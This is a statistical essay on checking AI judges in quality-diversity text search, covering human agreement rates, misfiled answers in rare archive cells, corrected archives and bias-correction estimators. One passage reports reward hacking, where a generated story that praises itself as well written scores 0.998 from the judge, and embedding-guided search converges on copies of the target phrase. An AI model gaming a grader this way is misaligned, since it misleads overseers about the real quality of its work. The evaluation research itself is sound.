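People can't reliably sort opinions about vegetables into 20 levels of enthusiasm, so the researchers collapsed the judge's 20 bins into three categories to compare it with the annotators. Bins 0 to 8 became one category (negative, for example), bins 9 and 10 became neutral, and bins 11 to 19 became the other category. The researchers aimed to take one text each from bins 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, and used the nearest filled bin if one of these was empty.

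*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports four agreement rates:

- The two annotators chose the same category for 73% of texts.
- The judge's category matched an annotator's 73% of the time.
- When the annotators agreed with each other, the judge matched them on 82% of texts.
- When they agreed on a category other than neutral, it matched them on 95%.

By the first two figures, the judge agreed with a person about as often as a second person did. But two raters choosing at random among three equally common categories would agree a third of the time. Correcting the 73% agreement for chance gives (0.73 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.60. This is below 0.667, the lower of Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, so single labels were unreliable whether the judge or a person gave them.

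The 95% agreement covers only half of the texts. For each text, the appendix gives the average of the two annotators' labels and the gap between them, which is enough to recover both labels. The 24 experiments with an AI judge included 120 texts. The annotators agreed on a non-neutral category for 60, and the judge matched them on 57 (95%). They agreed that another 28 were neutral, but the judge had put only 15 of those (54%) in its neutral bins. The annotators disagreed with each other on the remaining 32.

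Sorting the same 240 labels by the judge's bin shows where the trouble was:

| Judge's bin (or nearest filled) | First category | Neutral | Second category | Labels matching the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 3 | 0 | 94% |
| 6 | 23 | 22 | 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 6 | 37 | 5 | 77% |
| 13 | 1 | 18 | 29 | 60% |
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 83% |

The judge was good at telling one side from the other. Only four of the 240 human labels were on the opposite side from the judge's, and no two annotators put the same text on opposite sides. Almost all the disagreement was about whether a text was neutral or took a side.

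The judge scored each text from 0 to 1, and bin 6 holds scores between 0.04 and 0.05. Scores this low mean the judge rated these texts as very likely to belong on the first side, yet more than half of the annotators' labels put them elsewhere. Redrawing the boundaries wouldn't solve this. Counting bins 6 and 13 as neutral would reduce the judge's matches from 174 labels to 162, because the annotators were split over these texts.

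Placing an item correctly in an archive with two axes requires both labels to be right. If a judge matched a person 73% of the time on each axis and its errors on the two were independent, it would match on both only 53% of the time. This estimate is for a nine-cell grid, which is far coarser than the 100-cell car-ban archive.

### What three categories leave untested

Ratings in three categories cannot validate a judge's sorting into 20 bins. A judge that put every text on the correct side but scattered the negative ones at random among bins 0 to 8 could still have reached 73%. Its archive would appear to hold nine kinds of negative opinion when readers might distinguish two.

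The recovered labels support a little more than the headline figures do. If the first category is scored as 0, neutral as 0.5 and the second as 1, the average labels for the five sampled bins are 0.03, 0.29, 0.49, 0.79 and 0.92. These averages are in the right order, at least for bins this far apart. The study didn't test neighbouring bins, because raters never saw a text from bin 15 beside one from bin 16, for example.

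The choice of bins also affects the result of a search. Compared with equal bins, the researchers' uneven bins gave a significantly higher QD score for opinions and a significantly lower one for story genre. Coverage of 20 bins therefore depends partly on where the 19 boundaries between them are placed, and this study can't show that readers would notice most of those boundaries.

### Alpha for one set of five stories

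QDAIF's default version produced the following set of stories, sorted by ending. The appendix doesn't identify which annotator gave which label, but alpha doesn't depend on that.

| Judge's bin | 0 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | tragic | tragic | tragic | neutral | happy |
| Other label | tragic | neutral | neutral | happy | happy |

The annotators agreed on two stories out of five. Together they used "tragic" four times, "neutral" three times and "happy" three times, so the mid-ranks are 2.5, 6 and 9. A disagreement between tragic and neutral counts as 3.5², or 12.25, and one between neutral and happy counts as 3², or 9. The three disagreements add up to 33.5, an average of 6.7 per story, compared with an expected average of 16.33 for two labels drawn at random. Ordinal alpha is 1 − 6.7 ÷ 16.33 = 0.59. Nominal alpha is only 0.18.

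Five stories are far too few to rely on, and the other two sets from the same version of the search had perfect agreement. Across all 120 texts, ordinal alpha between the annotators is 0.79, which would allow tentative conclusions about roughly where texts lie on the scale. Nominal alpha is 0.60, which is too low for sorting them into categories.

### The human QD score

To get a human counterpart of the judge's QD score, the researchers averaged an annotator's quality ratings within each category the annotator found in the set, then added the averages. A category the annotator didn't find counts as zero. The highest possible total is 15, from three categories that each average 5, so dividing by 15 makes the maximum score 1.

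For QDAIF's opinion pieces, the average ratings were 3.75 for negative texts, 2.5 for neutral ones and 3 for positive ones. The human QD score was therefore 9.25 ÷ 15, or 0.617.

The most interesting comparison is with a baseline that used no search. It showed the model the same three hand-written examples every time and collected the outputs.

| | Fixed prompt | QDAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Human QD score, opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 |
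| Human QD score, story genre | 0.650 | 0.767 |
| Human QD score, story ending | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| Average human QD score | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Average quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.90 |

QDAIF significantly outperformed the fixed-prompt baseline, and every other baseline the researchers tested at first, on the AI judge's QD score for both opinions and stories. With human raters, its lead over the fixed prompt was 0.005. The paper fairly calls QDAIF "competitive with or better" than the baselines, but a tie between an evolutionary search and a fixed prompt hardly confirms the judge's result.

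Even the 0.005 gap depended on one annotator's label for one story. In that story, from the fixed prompt's set, a politician hires a spy to seduce his wife, and the spy gets caught. One annotator called the ending tragic and the other called it neutral. By the second annotator's labels, the set had no tragic ending, and it earned 8.5 points out of 15. If that annotator had chosen "tragic", the set would have earned 12, and the fixed prompt's average would have been 0.806, well above QDAIF's.

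The agreement rates in this comparison are just as uncertain. The annotators agreed on 12 of QDAIF's 15 texts (80%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%) and on 13 of the fixed prompt's 15. The judge matched 25 of the 30 labels for QDAIF's texts and 24 of the 30 for the fixed prompt's.

### A sample that hides empty bins

The tie may be partly due to how the researchers chose the texts. The judge's QD score rises with each bin a search fills, but when a bin was empty, the human study used the nearest filled bin instead, which removed most of the advantage of filling more bins.

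The stories generated with the fixed prompt and sorted by genre left bins 17 to 19 empty. The study needed a text from bin 19, so it used one from bin 16, a story in which the politician turns out to be a vampire. Both annotators called it horror, so the fixed prompt got full credit for that end of the scale. The three empty bins could have lowered its score from the judge by up to three points out of 20. Two of the fixed prompt's three sets needed a substitute, while none of the three from QDAIF's default version did.

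So the human result neither confirms nor refutes QDAIF's better coverage. An auditor who wants to test coverage should leave any gaps in the sample unfilled and report them. Sampling more of the filled bins would also help, because five texts per archive can cover at most five bins.

The human QD score also can't detect repetition, because the annotators rated texts one by one and nobody asked them whether the five texts in a set looked varied together. QDAIF's stories sorted by ending scored 0.933, the second-highest result among the 28 sets. In three of the five stories, a rich politician hires a spy to steal something, and the politician's son recognises the spy and calls the police. The spy is executed in the first version, charged with treason in the second and free in the third. The endings differ, as the axis requires, but anyone reading the whole set would find it less varied than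 0.933 suggests.

### High scores that readers did not share

Over most of the judge's scoring range, people gave higher ratings to texts that the judge scored higher. This relationship disappeared at the top of the range, between 0.995 and 1.

The judge and the annotators disagreed most clearly on the opinion pieces. The judge scored QDAIF's five texts between 0.995 and 0.999, and the fixed prompt's five between 0.905 and 0.991. Both annotators gave all of the fixed prompt's texts 5 out of 5, but their ratings of QDAIF's texts averaged 3.2. In the QDAIF text that the judge scored highest, at 0.999, the writer says three times that they would rather eat vegetables than meat at a restaurant. The annotators' ratings of that text averaged 2.5.

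The prompts partly explain the difference. To assess the quality of opinion texts, the judge was asked only whether the text was about the topic, while the annotators also considered flow and repetition. A text that repeats the topic in every sentence is still about the topic, so the judge may have answered its question correctly. An auditor should check that the raters and the judge have the same instructions before calling a difference between them an error.

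That excuse doesn't apply to the stories, where the prompt asked for good flow and an interesting plot and warned against repetition. One search produced a "story" that only introduces a spook and a wealthy politician and then adds, "It has a lot of suspense and is well written." The judge scored it 0.998, but both annotators gave it the lowest possible rating. The high score apparently came from the text's praise of itself, which the researchers count as reward hacking.

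This last text came from a version of the search that started without the three hand-written examples. Leaving them out changed the QD score based on the judge's ratings by less than the margin of error, but it halved the human QD score, from 0.772 to 0.383. The judge's labels also matched the annotators' labels only 60% of the time, down from 83%. When the search produced new texts by replacing one example in the prompt at a time instead of all of them, the human QD score without the hand-written examples rose to 0.540.

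The examples probably kept the search close to the kind of text on which the judge was reliable. During fine-tuning, the researchers tested the judge on a standard set of positive and negative film reviews. It was right 96% of the time, close to its 95% accuracy on archive texts with a clear category. This test on ordinary reviews gave no warning of how the judge would handle neutral or strange texts.

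### Better stories, worse labels

The researchers also tried to improve the judge by putting examples in its prompt, each a story with its correct genre. They compared prompts with two, four and eight examples against the usual prompt, which had none.

| Examples in the judge's prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels matching annotators' | 80.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Average quality rating by annotators | 3.43 | 3.10 | 3.93 | 4.03 |

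With four or eight examples, the annotators liked the stories better but disagreed more with the judge about their genre. They called fewer of the stories romances, and most of the disagreements were over stories the judge had labeled as romance. The researchers suggest that the order or wording of the examples may have contributed.

These samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 30 labels per version, so 80% and 56.7% would be 24 and 17 labels. But the direction of the difference still shows the risk of collecting only quality ratings. An auditor who did that would have chosen the prompt with eight examples and got an archive of enjoyable stories in which more than four in ten labels contradicted the readers' own.

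A larger writing model had a similar but milder effect. When the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average quality rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03 and agreement on genre fell from 80% to 73%. The drop in agreement may be noise, since it would amount to only two of 30 labels.

### Embeddings in place of the judge

For the opinion pieces, the researchers ran the same search with embeddings instead of the judge. A text's quality was its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Its position on the axis depended on which of two phrases its embedding was closer to, one describing a positive piece and the other a negative piece.

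The search soon converged on near-copies of the target phrase. One elite, "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", scored above 0.92 for quality, but both annotators rated it 1 out of 5.

| Average over four versions of the search | Embeddings | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human QD score | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Quality rating | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Labels matching annotators' | 27 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
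| Texts on which annotators agreed | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Embeddings were clearly the worse measure of quality, but the evidence that they were also worse at sorting texts by sentiment is much weaker. The difference is four labels out of 40, and the two measures labelled different texts because each guided its own search. Annotators also agreed less on the texts from the embedding searches, which shows that those texts were harder to classify. A fair test would have both measures sort the same texts and compare each with the same human labels.

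So these results are a good reason not to use embeddings to choose which texts the search keeps. They don't show that embeddings are useless for measuring the spread of a finished archive, where no search is optimizing against them.

### Human checks since 2023

Later searches have not always repeated the human study. *DéjàQ* uses the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to sort maths problems by setting, such as professional or recreational. The researchers devised the settings by reading problem templates, but they mention no human check of the model's labels in their description of the method. Mislabelling matters less there than it does for opinions, because software can still verify the answer to a problem in the wrong cell, and the archive is meant to train a model, not to represent what people think.

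In *QD-Rec*, the average distance between entries barely changed in any of the eight test scenarios, so human raters would have more questions to resolve there.

More recently, researchers who train models to write more varied texts, without building an archive, have checked their judges against human raters. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the raters agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. Both rates are much higher than QDAIF's, but neither is corrected for chance. The raters also agreed considerably less on measures of diversity, which include the coverage of genres, tones and styles, than on measures of quality. On diversity, the judge agreed with the raters slightly more often than they agreed with one another. According to the paper, this may be because the judge only had to match their combined verdict.

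*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) also found good agreement on clear cases, as QDAIF did. Its judge grouped correct solutions to maths problems by their underlying approach. The judge agreed with the human reference labels 85% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. It contradicted the reference labels on only two of the 64 cases where all the annotators agreed. This is reassuring about the judge's competence, but an archive also has cells for unclear cases, so agreement measured only on clear cases overstates agreement across the whole grid.

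Other studies have asked people whether a whole set looks varied, which QDAIF's annotators were never asked. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students with a background in language technology compared two systems on 50 topics, with five short stories from each system per topic. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.720 on which set was more creative overall, 0.417 on which was more diverse and −0.167 on which was better written. *CreativeInstruct* attributes the last figure to the small sample, drops quality from the human comparison and relies on automatic measures instead. The study therefore provides no human support for its automatic measures of quality, the question on which the raters disagreed most.

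*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) similarly compared a model trained with its method, DQO, with a baseline on 18 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average preference for DQO's responses as the more diverse was 0.67 for the judge and 0.66 for the human evaluators. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the 18 pairs it prints have a correlation of only about 0.41, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7.

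The two findings are compatible. People and the judge both favoured DQO on nearly every prompt, so they were bound to agree on most of them. The human study supports the claim that DQO's responses are more varied overall, but it offers little evidence that the judge can tell which prompts had large gains and which had small ones. An archive requires finer judgements, because the judge has to place each answer individually.

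## Misfiled answers in rare cells, and how to sample for them

A judge can sort 98% of answers correctly and still fill a cell mostly with answers that don't belong there. This is most likely when very few answers belong in the cell, because even a small error rate among all the others can put more wrong answers in it than there are right ones.

Suppose a search on the car-ban question generates 2,000 candidate answers, including those it discards. Only 20 of them express strong opposition to the ban in the name of tradition. The judge correctly assigns 90% of these, or 18, to the cell for that position. It also wrongly assigns 2% of the other 1,980 to that cell, which adds about 40. Only 18 of the roughly 58 answers in the cell (31%) belong there.

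The same judge does much better with a common position, and worse with one that nobody holds:

| | Common position | Rare position | Position nobody holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that hold it | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Correctly filed in the cell | 360 | 18 | 0 |
| Wrongly filed in the cell | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the cell that belongs there | 92% | 31% | 0% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 96.4% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
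| Nominal alpha for this cell | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.01 |

Agreement rises from left to right while the cell's contents get worse. In the last column, the cell counts as filled, but it should be empty because no candidate belongs in it.

Alpha reveals the problem only if the auditor computes it for this one cell, with each answer coded as in or out. Over the whole grid, 42 errors among 2,000 candidates barely lower it. A random sample of candidates doesn't help much either, because a sample of 200, the size of the human check in the POLI-SHIFT study of stance judges, would contain about two answers that express the rare position and about six that the judge filed under it.

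### How the search favours mistakes

The archive keeps only the highest-scoring of the 58 answers. If the correctly filed and misfiled answers are equally good on average, this elite has a 31% chance of belonging in its cell. But the misfiled answers may well score higher, since a language model can probably write a polished answer more easily for a popular position than for an unpopular one.

Even a small scoring advantage for misfiled answers can make the top-scoring answer almost always a misfiled one. Suppose the scores of the 40 misfiled answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the 18 correctly filed answers between 0 and 0.9. The chance that a correctly filed answer has the highest score then falls from 31% to about 0.5%, because the highest of the 40 misfiled scores is almost always above 0.9.

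Robotics researchers know this problem well. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for different ways a legged robot can walk. A faulty sensor reading makes a robot that walks on four legs appear to walk on three. Because it is faster than any robot that really walks on three legs, it takes their place, and the final collection contains no three-legged walkers.

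Longer searches also produce more false coverage. If a judge misfiles 2% of answers and scatters them evenly over the other 99 cells of the grid, any one cell receives a wrong answer about once in 5,000 candidates. A cell where no answer could truly belong would still have a 33% chance of being filled after 2,000 candidates and 98% after 20,000. Real errors cluster, so some of these cells would fill sooner and others never. Coverage that keeps climbing late in a run may therefore partly reflect the judge's accumulated mistakes.

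Because the search varies answers it already has, it may also produce dozens of near-copies of one ambiguous text until the judge puts one in a new cell. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, saw the same thing with simulated robots, where MAP-Elites repeatedly tested similar solutions until some got lucky evaluations. They compared it with a version that generated random solutions without building on earlier ones. On one of four tasks, a two-legged walking robot, the random version had the better collection after both were remeasured.

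They also discuss an earlier finding that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose behaviour varies a lot from one trial to the next. Such a solution can turn up in several cells, which gives it more chances to survive, and it can reach cells that steadier solutions rarely reach. The equivalent in an archive of opinions is an answer that readers could interpret in several ways, so we should expect ambiguous answers to be more common in rare cells than elsewhere.

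### Illusory and corrected archives

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call an archive illusory if its solutions may sit in cells where their usual behaviour doesn't belong. The remedy is a corrected archive, which they build in three steps:

1. Measure every solution in the archive again many times.
2. Move each solution to the cell that matches its average behaviour.
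3. If several solutions land in the same cell, keep the one with the best average quality.

Coverage and the QD score are then calculated from the corrected archive. The extra measurements are used only to evaluate the result and are not fed back into the search.

Grillotti and colleagues tested three simulated robots (a jointed arm, a two-legged walker and a four-legged one), each with a grid of 1,024 cells, and measured each solution 1,024 times. They calculated the share of each solution's measurements that fell in its corrected cell, then added up these shares over the whole archive. The total would be 1,024 if every cell held a perfectly consistent solution. For ordinary MAP-Elites, it was 319 for the arm, 20 for the two-legged walker and 13 for the four-legged one. The totals are low both because some cells emptied after correction and because the remaining solutions were inconsistent.

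Earlier work generally took the average of 50 measurements. Flageat and Cully chose 512 after comparing smaller numbers with 16,384, because the error had levelled off by 512. They used the median instead of the average, although the two performed about equally well.

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) expresses the damage as a loss, the drop from the original score to the corrected one divided by the original score. If coverage falls from 80% to 57%, the loss is 23 ÷ 80, or 29%. The loss is useful to report for an archive of opinions because two searches with the same original coverage can have very different losses.

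Some algorithms correct the archive while the search is still running. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a problem with this in its review of earlier work. When a second measurement shows that an elite belongs in a different cell, moving it leaves its old cell empty. The search has already discarded the solutions that did belong there, because they lost to the misfiled one.

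The usual fix is to keep several solutions per cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues propose a method that keeps eight and uses a quarter of its measurements on solutions already in the archive. If a search on the car-ban question also kept several answers per cell, an auditor who found that the top one was misfiled could check the next before declaring the cell empty.

Flageat and Cully found that measuring each new solution many times before admitting it tended to hinder the search. Strict entry tests remove unreliable early solutions that can lead to good ones later. Their results favoured admitting diverse solutions first and checking them afterwards. A human audit at the end of a run follows the same order.

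### Why asking the judge again is not enough

The robot method works because the errors are random. A sensor that reads too high on one trial reads too low on another, so the average of many trials is close to the true value. Repeated calls can also average out the random part of a language model's errors, but not a misreading that recurs on nearly every call.

Repeating calls and taking the majority label makes the judge more consistent, but it can also make a wrong label more likely. If the judge labels an answer correctly on 70% of calls, the majority label from nine independent calls is correct about 90% of the time. If it labels an answer correctly on only 30% of calls, perhaps because it tends to miss the sarcasm, and gives the same wrong label on the rest, the majority label from nine calls is wrong about 90% of the time.

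Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether a language model's response contained a stereotype. The judge labelled 200 responses twice, at the setting that minimises randomness, and gave the same label both times to 188 (94%). More calls would therefore remove little random error, but consistent labels can still be wrong, so they also compared the judge with people.

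### Refiling the elites by human labels

Human raters can replace the repeated measurements in a corrected archive. Several people label each elite without seeing the judge's label. The auditor then moves the elite to the cell given by the raters' median stance level and most common value label. Corrected coverage is the share of cells filled after all the moves.

The median suits an ordered scale because one unusual rating can't shift it far. If five raters give the sarcastic answer about ambulances 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, the median is 1 (strongly against). The average would be 2, which would put the answer in a milder cell because one rater missed the sarcasm.

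The median can still mislead when raters split into two camps. Four ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a median of 3, so the answer would go under neutral even though no rater chose it. Flageat and Cully warn of the same problem with robots, where a median may describe a behaviour unlike any that the robot showed. An odd number of raters ensures that the median is a level somebody chose, but it is better to report such answers separately as unsettled, because they don't fill any cell reliably.

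One rater per answer is too few. If a careful rater mislabels one answer in ten, an archive of 80 elites with no misfiled answers would appear to have about eight. With three raters who make independent mistakes at the same rate, two or more would be wrong about only 2.8% of answers, or roughly two in 80. Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they all share.

### Choosing which answers to check

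The simplest plan is to check every elite. Three raters for each of the 80 elites makes 240 ratings, or about four hours of work at a minute each. For an archive of this size, that time is well spent because it avoids the confusion that a sample can cause. A full 1,024-cell grid, the size used for robots, would take more than 50 hours, and an auditor with a fixed budget might do better to check fewer answers with more raters each.

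If a sample is necessary, the auditor should divide the elites into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each, rather than take a simple random sample. Stance level is an obvious way to divide them, because a judge may handle moderate answers well but fail at one end of the scale. A simple random sample of 20 elites could easily include only one or two that the judge labelled "strongly against".

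Three kinds of cell deserve extra checks:

- **Rare cells**, where the judge filed few candidates during the search, because misfiled answers can easily outnumber correct ones there.
- **Extreme cells**, at either end of the stance scale, because sarcasm can turn one end into the other and a judge that rates everything too high will pile answers up at the top.
- **Borderline cells**, whose elites get different labels when the judge runs again, because a slight change in wording could have put them next door.

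The auditor must put each elite in exactly one stratum, even if it fits more than one description. Otherwise the auditor can't work out how many elites each checked answer represents. Answers the auditor picks by hand because they look suspicious are also worth checking, but they can't represent the whole archive, and neither can the five bins chosen for the human study in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*.

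Even with the judge's labels and quality scores hidden, raters who see the answers in grid order can easily guess the label of the eleventh answer after ten strongly supportive ones. Giving each rater a different random order prevents this and spreads the effects of tiredness over all the cells.

An archive also contains exactly one answer per cell, so raters who know this can sort answers by elimination. Mixing in some rejected candidates removes this clue.

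Rejected candidates can also include correct answers that the search found but the judge sent to the wrong cell, whereas checking elites shows only how many filled cells hold the wrong answer. In the opening example, the judge missed two of the 20 answers that held the rare position. If the search had produced only those two, the cell could have stayed empty even though the search had found answers that belonged in it.

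Random sampling is an impractical way to find such answers. About 1,942 candidates lie outside the rare cell and only two of them belong in it, so an auditor would need to read nearly 1,000 to find one. It makes more sense to start with candidates in neighbouring cells and any that the judge has ever placed in the rare cell on a repeated call. This search can show that a correct answer exists but can't rule one out.

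All of this requires a record of the search. Many programs discard a candidate as soon as it loses, so anyone planning an audit should save every candidate with its labels and scores from the start.

### When the checks find no mistakes

An auditor who checks 30 elites and finds none misfiled hasn't shown that the error rate is zero. If 10% of a large collection were misfiled, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042), and lower error rates make this more likely.

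When *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean checks, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300.

The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples, and more so when the auditor checks a large share of a small stratum. Suppose the auditor checks 10 of the 30 elites in a stratum and all are correct. The rule gives a limit of 30%, or nine misfiled elites. An exact count of the possible samples lowers the limit to six, because if seven or more were misfiled, the chance of 10 clean checks would be less than 4%. If the auditor checks all 30, no sampling uncertainty remains.

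The rule also shows why it helps to check the answers inside the rare cell. For 90% of that cell's answers to belong there, the judge could misfile only two of the 1,980 other candidates into it, an error rate of 0.1%. An auditor who sampled those 1,980 as if from a much larger pool would need around 3,000 checks without an error to establish a rate that low, which is more than the number of candidates. Reading the 58 answers that the judge put in the cell would show directly how many belong there.

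### Auditing the 100-cell archive

In the car-ban archive, 80 of the 100 cells are filled. Suppose 30 of these are common, meaning the judge filed many candidates there, and 50 are rare. The auditor has enough raters to check 40 elites and picks 10 at random from the common cells and 30 from the rare ones.

| | Common cells | Rare cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled, according to the judge | 30 | 50 | 80 |
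| Elites checked | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Misfiled among those checked | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Misfiled share | 10% | 40% | |
| Estimated misfiled in all cells | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Estimated cells confirmed | 27 | 30 | 57 |

The raters found that 13 of the 40 elites (32.5%) were misfiled. Applying that share to all 80 would give 26, which is too many because the sample contains three rare cells for every common one, while the archive has fewer than two. The auditor has to estimate each group separately and then add the estimates. That gives 3 misfiled elites in the 30 common cells (10%) and 20 in the 50 rare cells (40%), so about 23 elites are misfiled and about 57 cells are confirmed.

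The uncertainty also comes from each group separately. For a group of *N* cells with *n* checked and a misfiled share of *p*, the variance of the estimated number is

*N*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1) × (1 − *n*/*N*)

The last factor shrinks the variance because the auditor has already seen part of the group. The formula gives 6.0 for the common cells and 8.3 for the rare ones, which add up to 14.3. The square root of that is 3.8, and 1.96 times 3.8 is 7.4, so the 95% range for confirmed cells is roughly 50 to 64. This approximation is rough for the common cells, where it rests on a single misfiled answer. Since 27 elites have passed and 13 have failed, the true number must lie between 27 and 67.

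Putting most of the checks in rare cells was a good choice here. For a given number of checks, the range is narrowest when each group's share is proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which would mean 11 common cells and 29 rare ones. The auditor can't know *p* beforehand, but the opening calculation is a reason to expect more errors in rare cells.

A range of 50 to 64 is too wide for many comparisons. If a second search method had 75 filled cells according to the judge, its apparent shortfall of five cells would be smaller than the uncertainty about either archive. Checking all 80 elites would remove the sampling error, leaving only disagreement between raters.

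### Why 57 is a lower bound

The 57 confirmed cells are those whose current elite belongs there. Corrected coverage can't be lower than 57, since refiling leaves these elites in place and can only fill more cells. It can be higher, because some of the 23 misfiled answers may belong in one of the 20 cells that were empty, or in a cell whose own elite has just moved out. Many will land in a cell that already has a correct answer, which adds nothing to coverage.

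If none of the 23 lands in an unoccupied cell, corrected coverage is 57%. If each lands in a different unoccupied cell, coverage stays at 80%, although the archive would cover partly different positions. Two misfiled elites might also swap places. Only the raters' labels can show where the answers go, and a sample of 13 misfiled answers gives only a rough idea, because whether two answers land in the same cell depends on elites that nobody has checked.

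Restoring runners-up and rejected candidates could raise the figure further. When an auditor removes a misfiled elite, a correct answer that lost to it may still be on record. In the opening example, the rare cell held 18 correct answers, so removing one misfiled elite would be no reason to call the cell empty. Strictly, corrected coverage uses only the elites, so an auditor who also restores rejected answers should report that figure separately.

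The sampling range for the bound extends down to 50, so a cautious report would say "at least about 57, and possibly 50". The bound would also be too low if raters rejected correct elites, or too high if they shared the judge's misreadings.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Human labels are reliable but expensive, so several recent methods use a small set of them to correct the bias in a total based on many cheaper judge labels. These methods were developed to estimate things like the share of a model's answers that are correct, but an auditor can use them to estimate the share of candidates that take a certain stance.

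*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains the idea behind one of them. The method measures the judge's bias on the items that people have labelled and subtracts it from the judge's result on the rest. The estimate is unbiased, and more judge labels make it more precise.

For example, the auditor wants to know what share of the 2,000 candidates oppose the ban at all. Raters label a random 200 of them and find that 72, or 36%, oppose it. The judge finds only 62 of the same 200, or 31%. On the remaining 1,800 candidates, the judge's figure is 30%. Because the judge's figure was five percentage points too low on the sample that raters checked, the corrected estimate is 30% + 5 points = 35%.

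Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

estimate = human share in the checked set + λ × (judge's share in the rest − judge's share in the checked set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, 36% + (30% − 31%), while 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight.

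The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree. Suppose that, in the checked set, only the raters labelled 14 of the answers opposed and only the judge labelled another four opposed. With λ at 1, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the 200 human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the judge would take a little over 400 human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate in advance how many human labels a study needs for a given precision. It treats expert ratings as the standard wherever the question calls for a normative judgement.

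Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of true members of a category that it recognises, and its specificity, the share of non-members that it keeps out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If every answer it marked were wrong, it would still call 30% of them correct. If every answer were right, it would call 90% correct. The raw figure can be too high or too low, and the estimator reverses the distortion:

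true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the opening example, the judge put 2.88% of candidates in the rare cell, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The formula gives 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 1%, which matches the 20 candidates that hold the position. When no candidate holds it, the judge still puts 2% of candidates in the cell, and the formula gives zero.

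The correction is very sensitive to the judge's specificity, which nobody knows exactly. If the auditor's estimate were 0.975 instead of 0.98, the formula would give about nine candidates instead of 20. At 0.97 it would give a negative number. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels, so the correction is of little use for rare positions unless people have already labelled more answers than most audit budgets allow.

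Fiedler focuses on a different weakness. The formula divides any error in the calibration by Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When *J* is 0.2, the error becomes five times as large. A high *J* is therefore necessary for a reliable estimate, but it isn't sufficient. The judge in the rare-cell example has an excellent *J* of 0.88, and its estimate is still fragile because the position is so uncommon.

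### What these corrections assume

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If raters disagree about what counts as opposition to a car ban, the corrected figure reflects the majority's reading, and its margin of error doesn't account for the disagreement.

Both also need the human-labelled answers to represent the rest. PPI++ needs them to be a random sample of the answers in question. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use a calibration set from elsewhere, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. This is unlikely in an archive, because the search partly selects for answers the judge got wrong. Even if the judge is calibrated on all 2,000 candidates, its specificity may be much lower among the elites.

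Fiedler tested what happens when people reuse a calibration across models. Two AI judges marked answers to mathematics and biology exam questions by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B marked both models about equally well, with *J* values of 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, its *J* was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, using a single calibration for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

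Each search method's archive needs its own human checks, because different methods produce different kinds of text and a judge may classify some kinds more accurately than others. A researcher who measures the judge's accuracy on a baseline's answers and assumes it holds for an evolved archive could rank the two in the wrong order.

Another obstacle to using these methods for coverage is that coverage is not an average over answers, since one correct answer fills a cell as well as 50 do. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* addresses a related mismatch in search engines, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. The paper reformulates the problem to make the standard method work, but that solution doesn't automatically carry over to cells.

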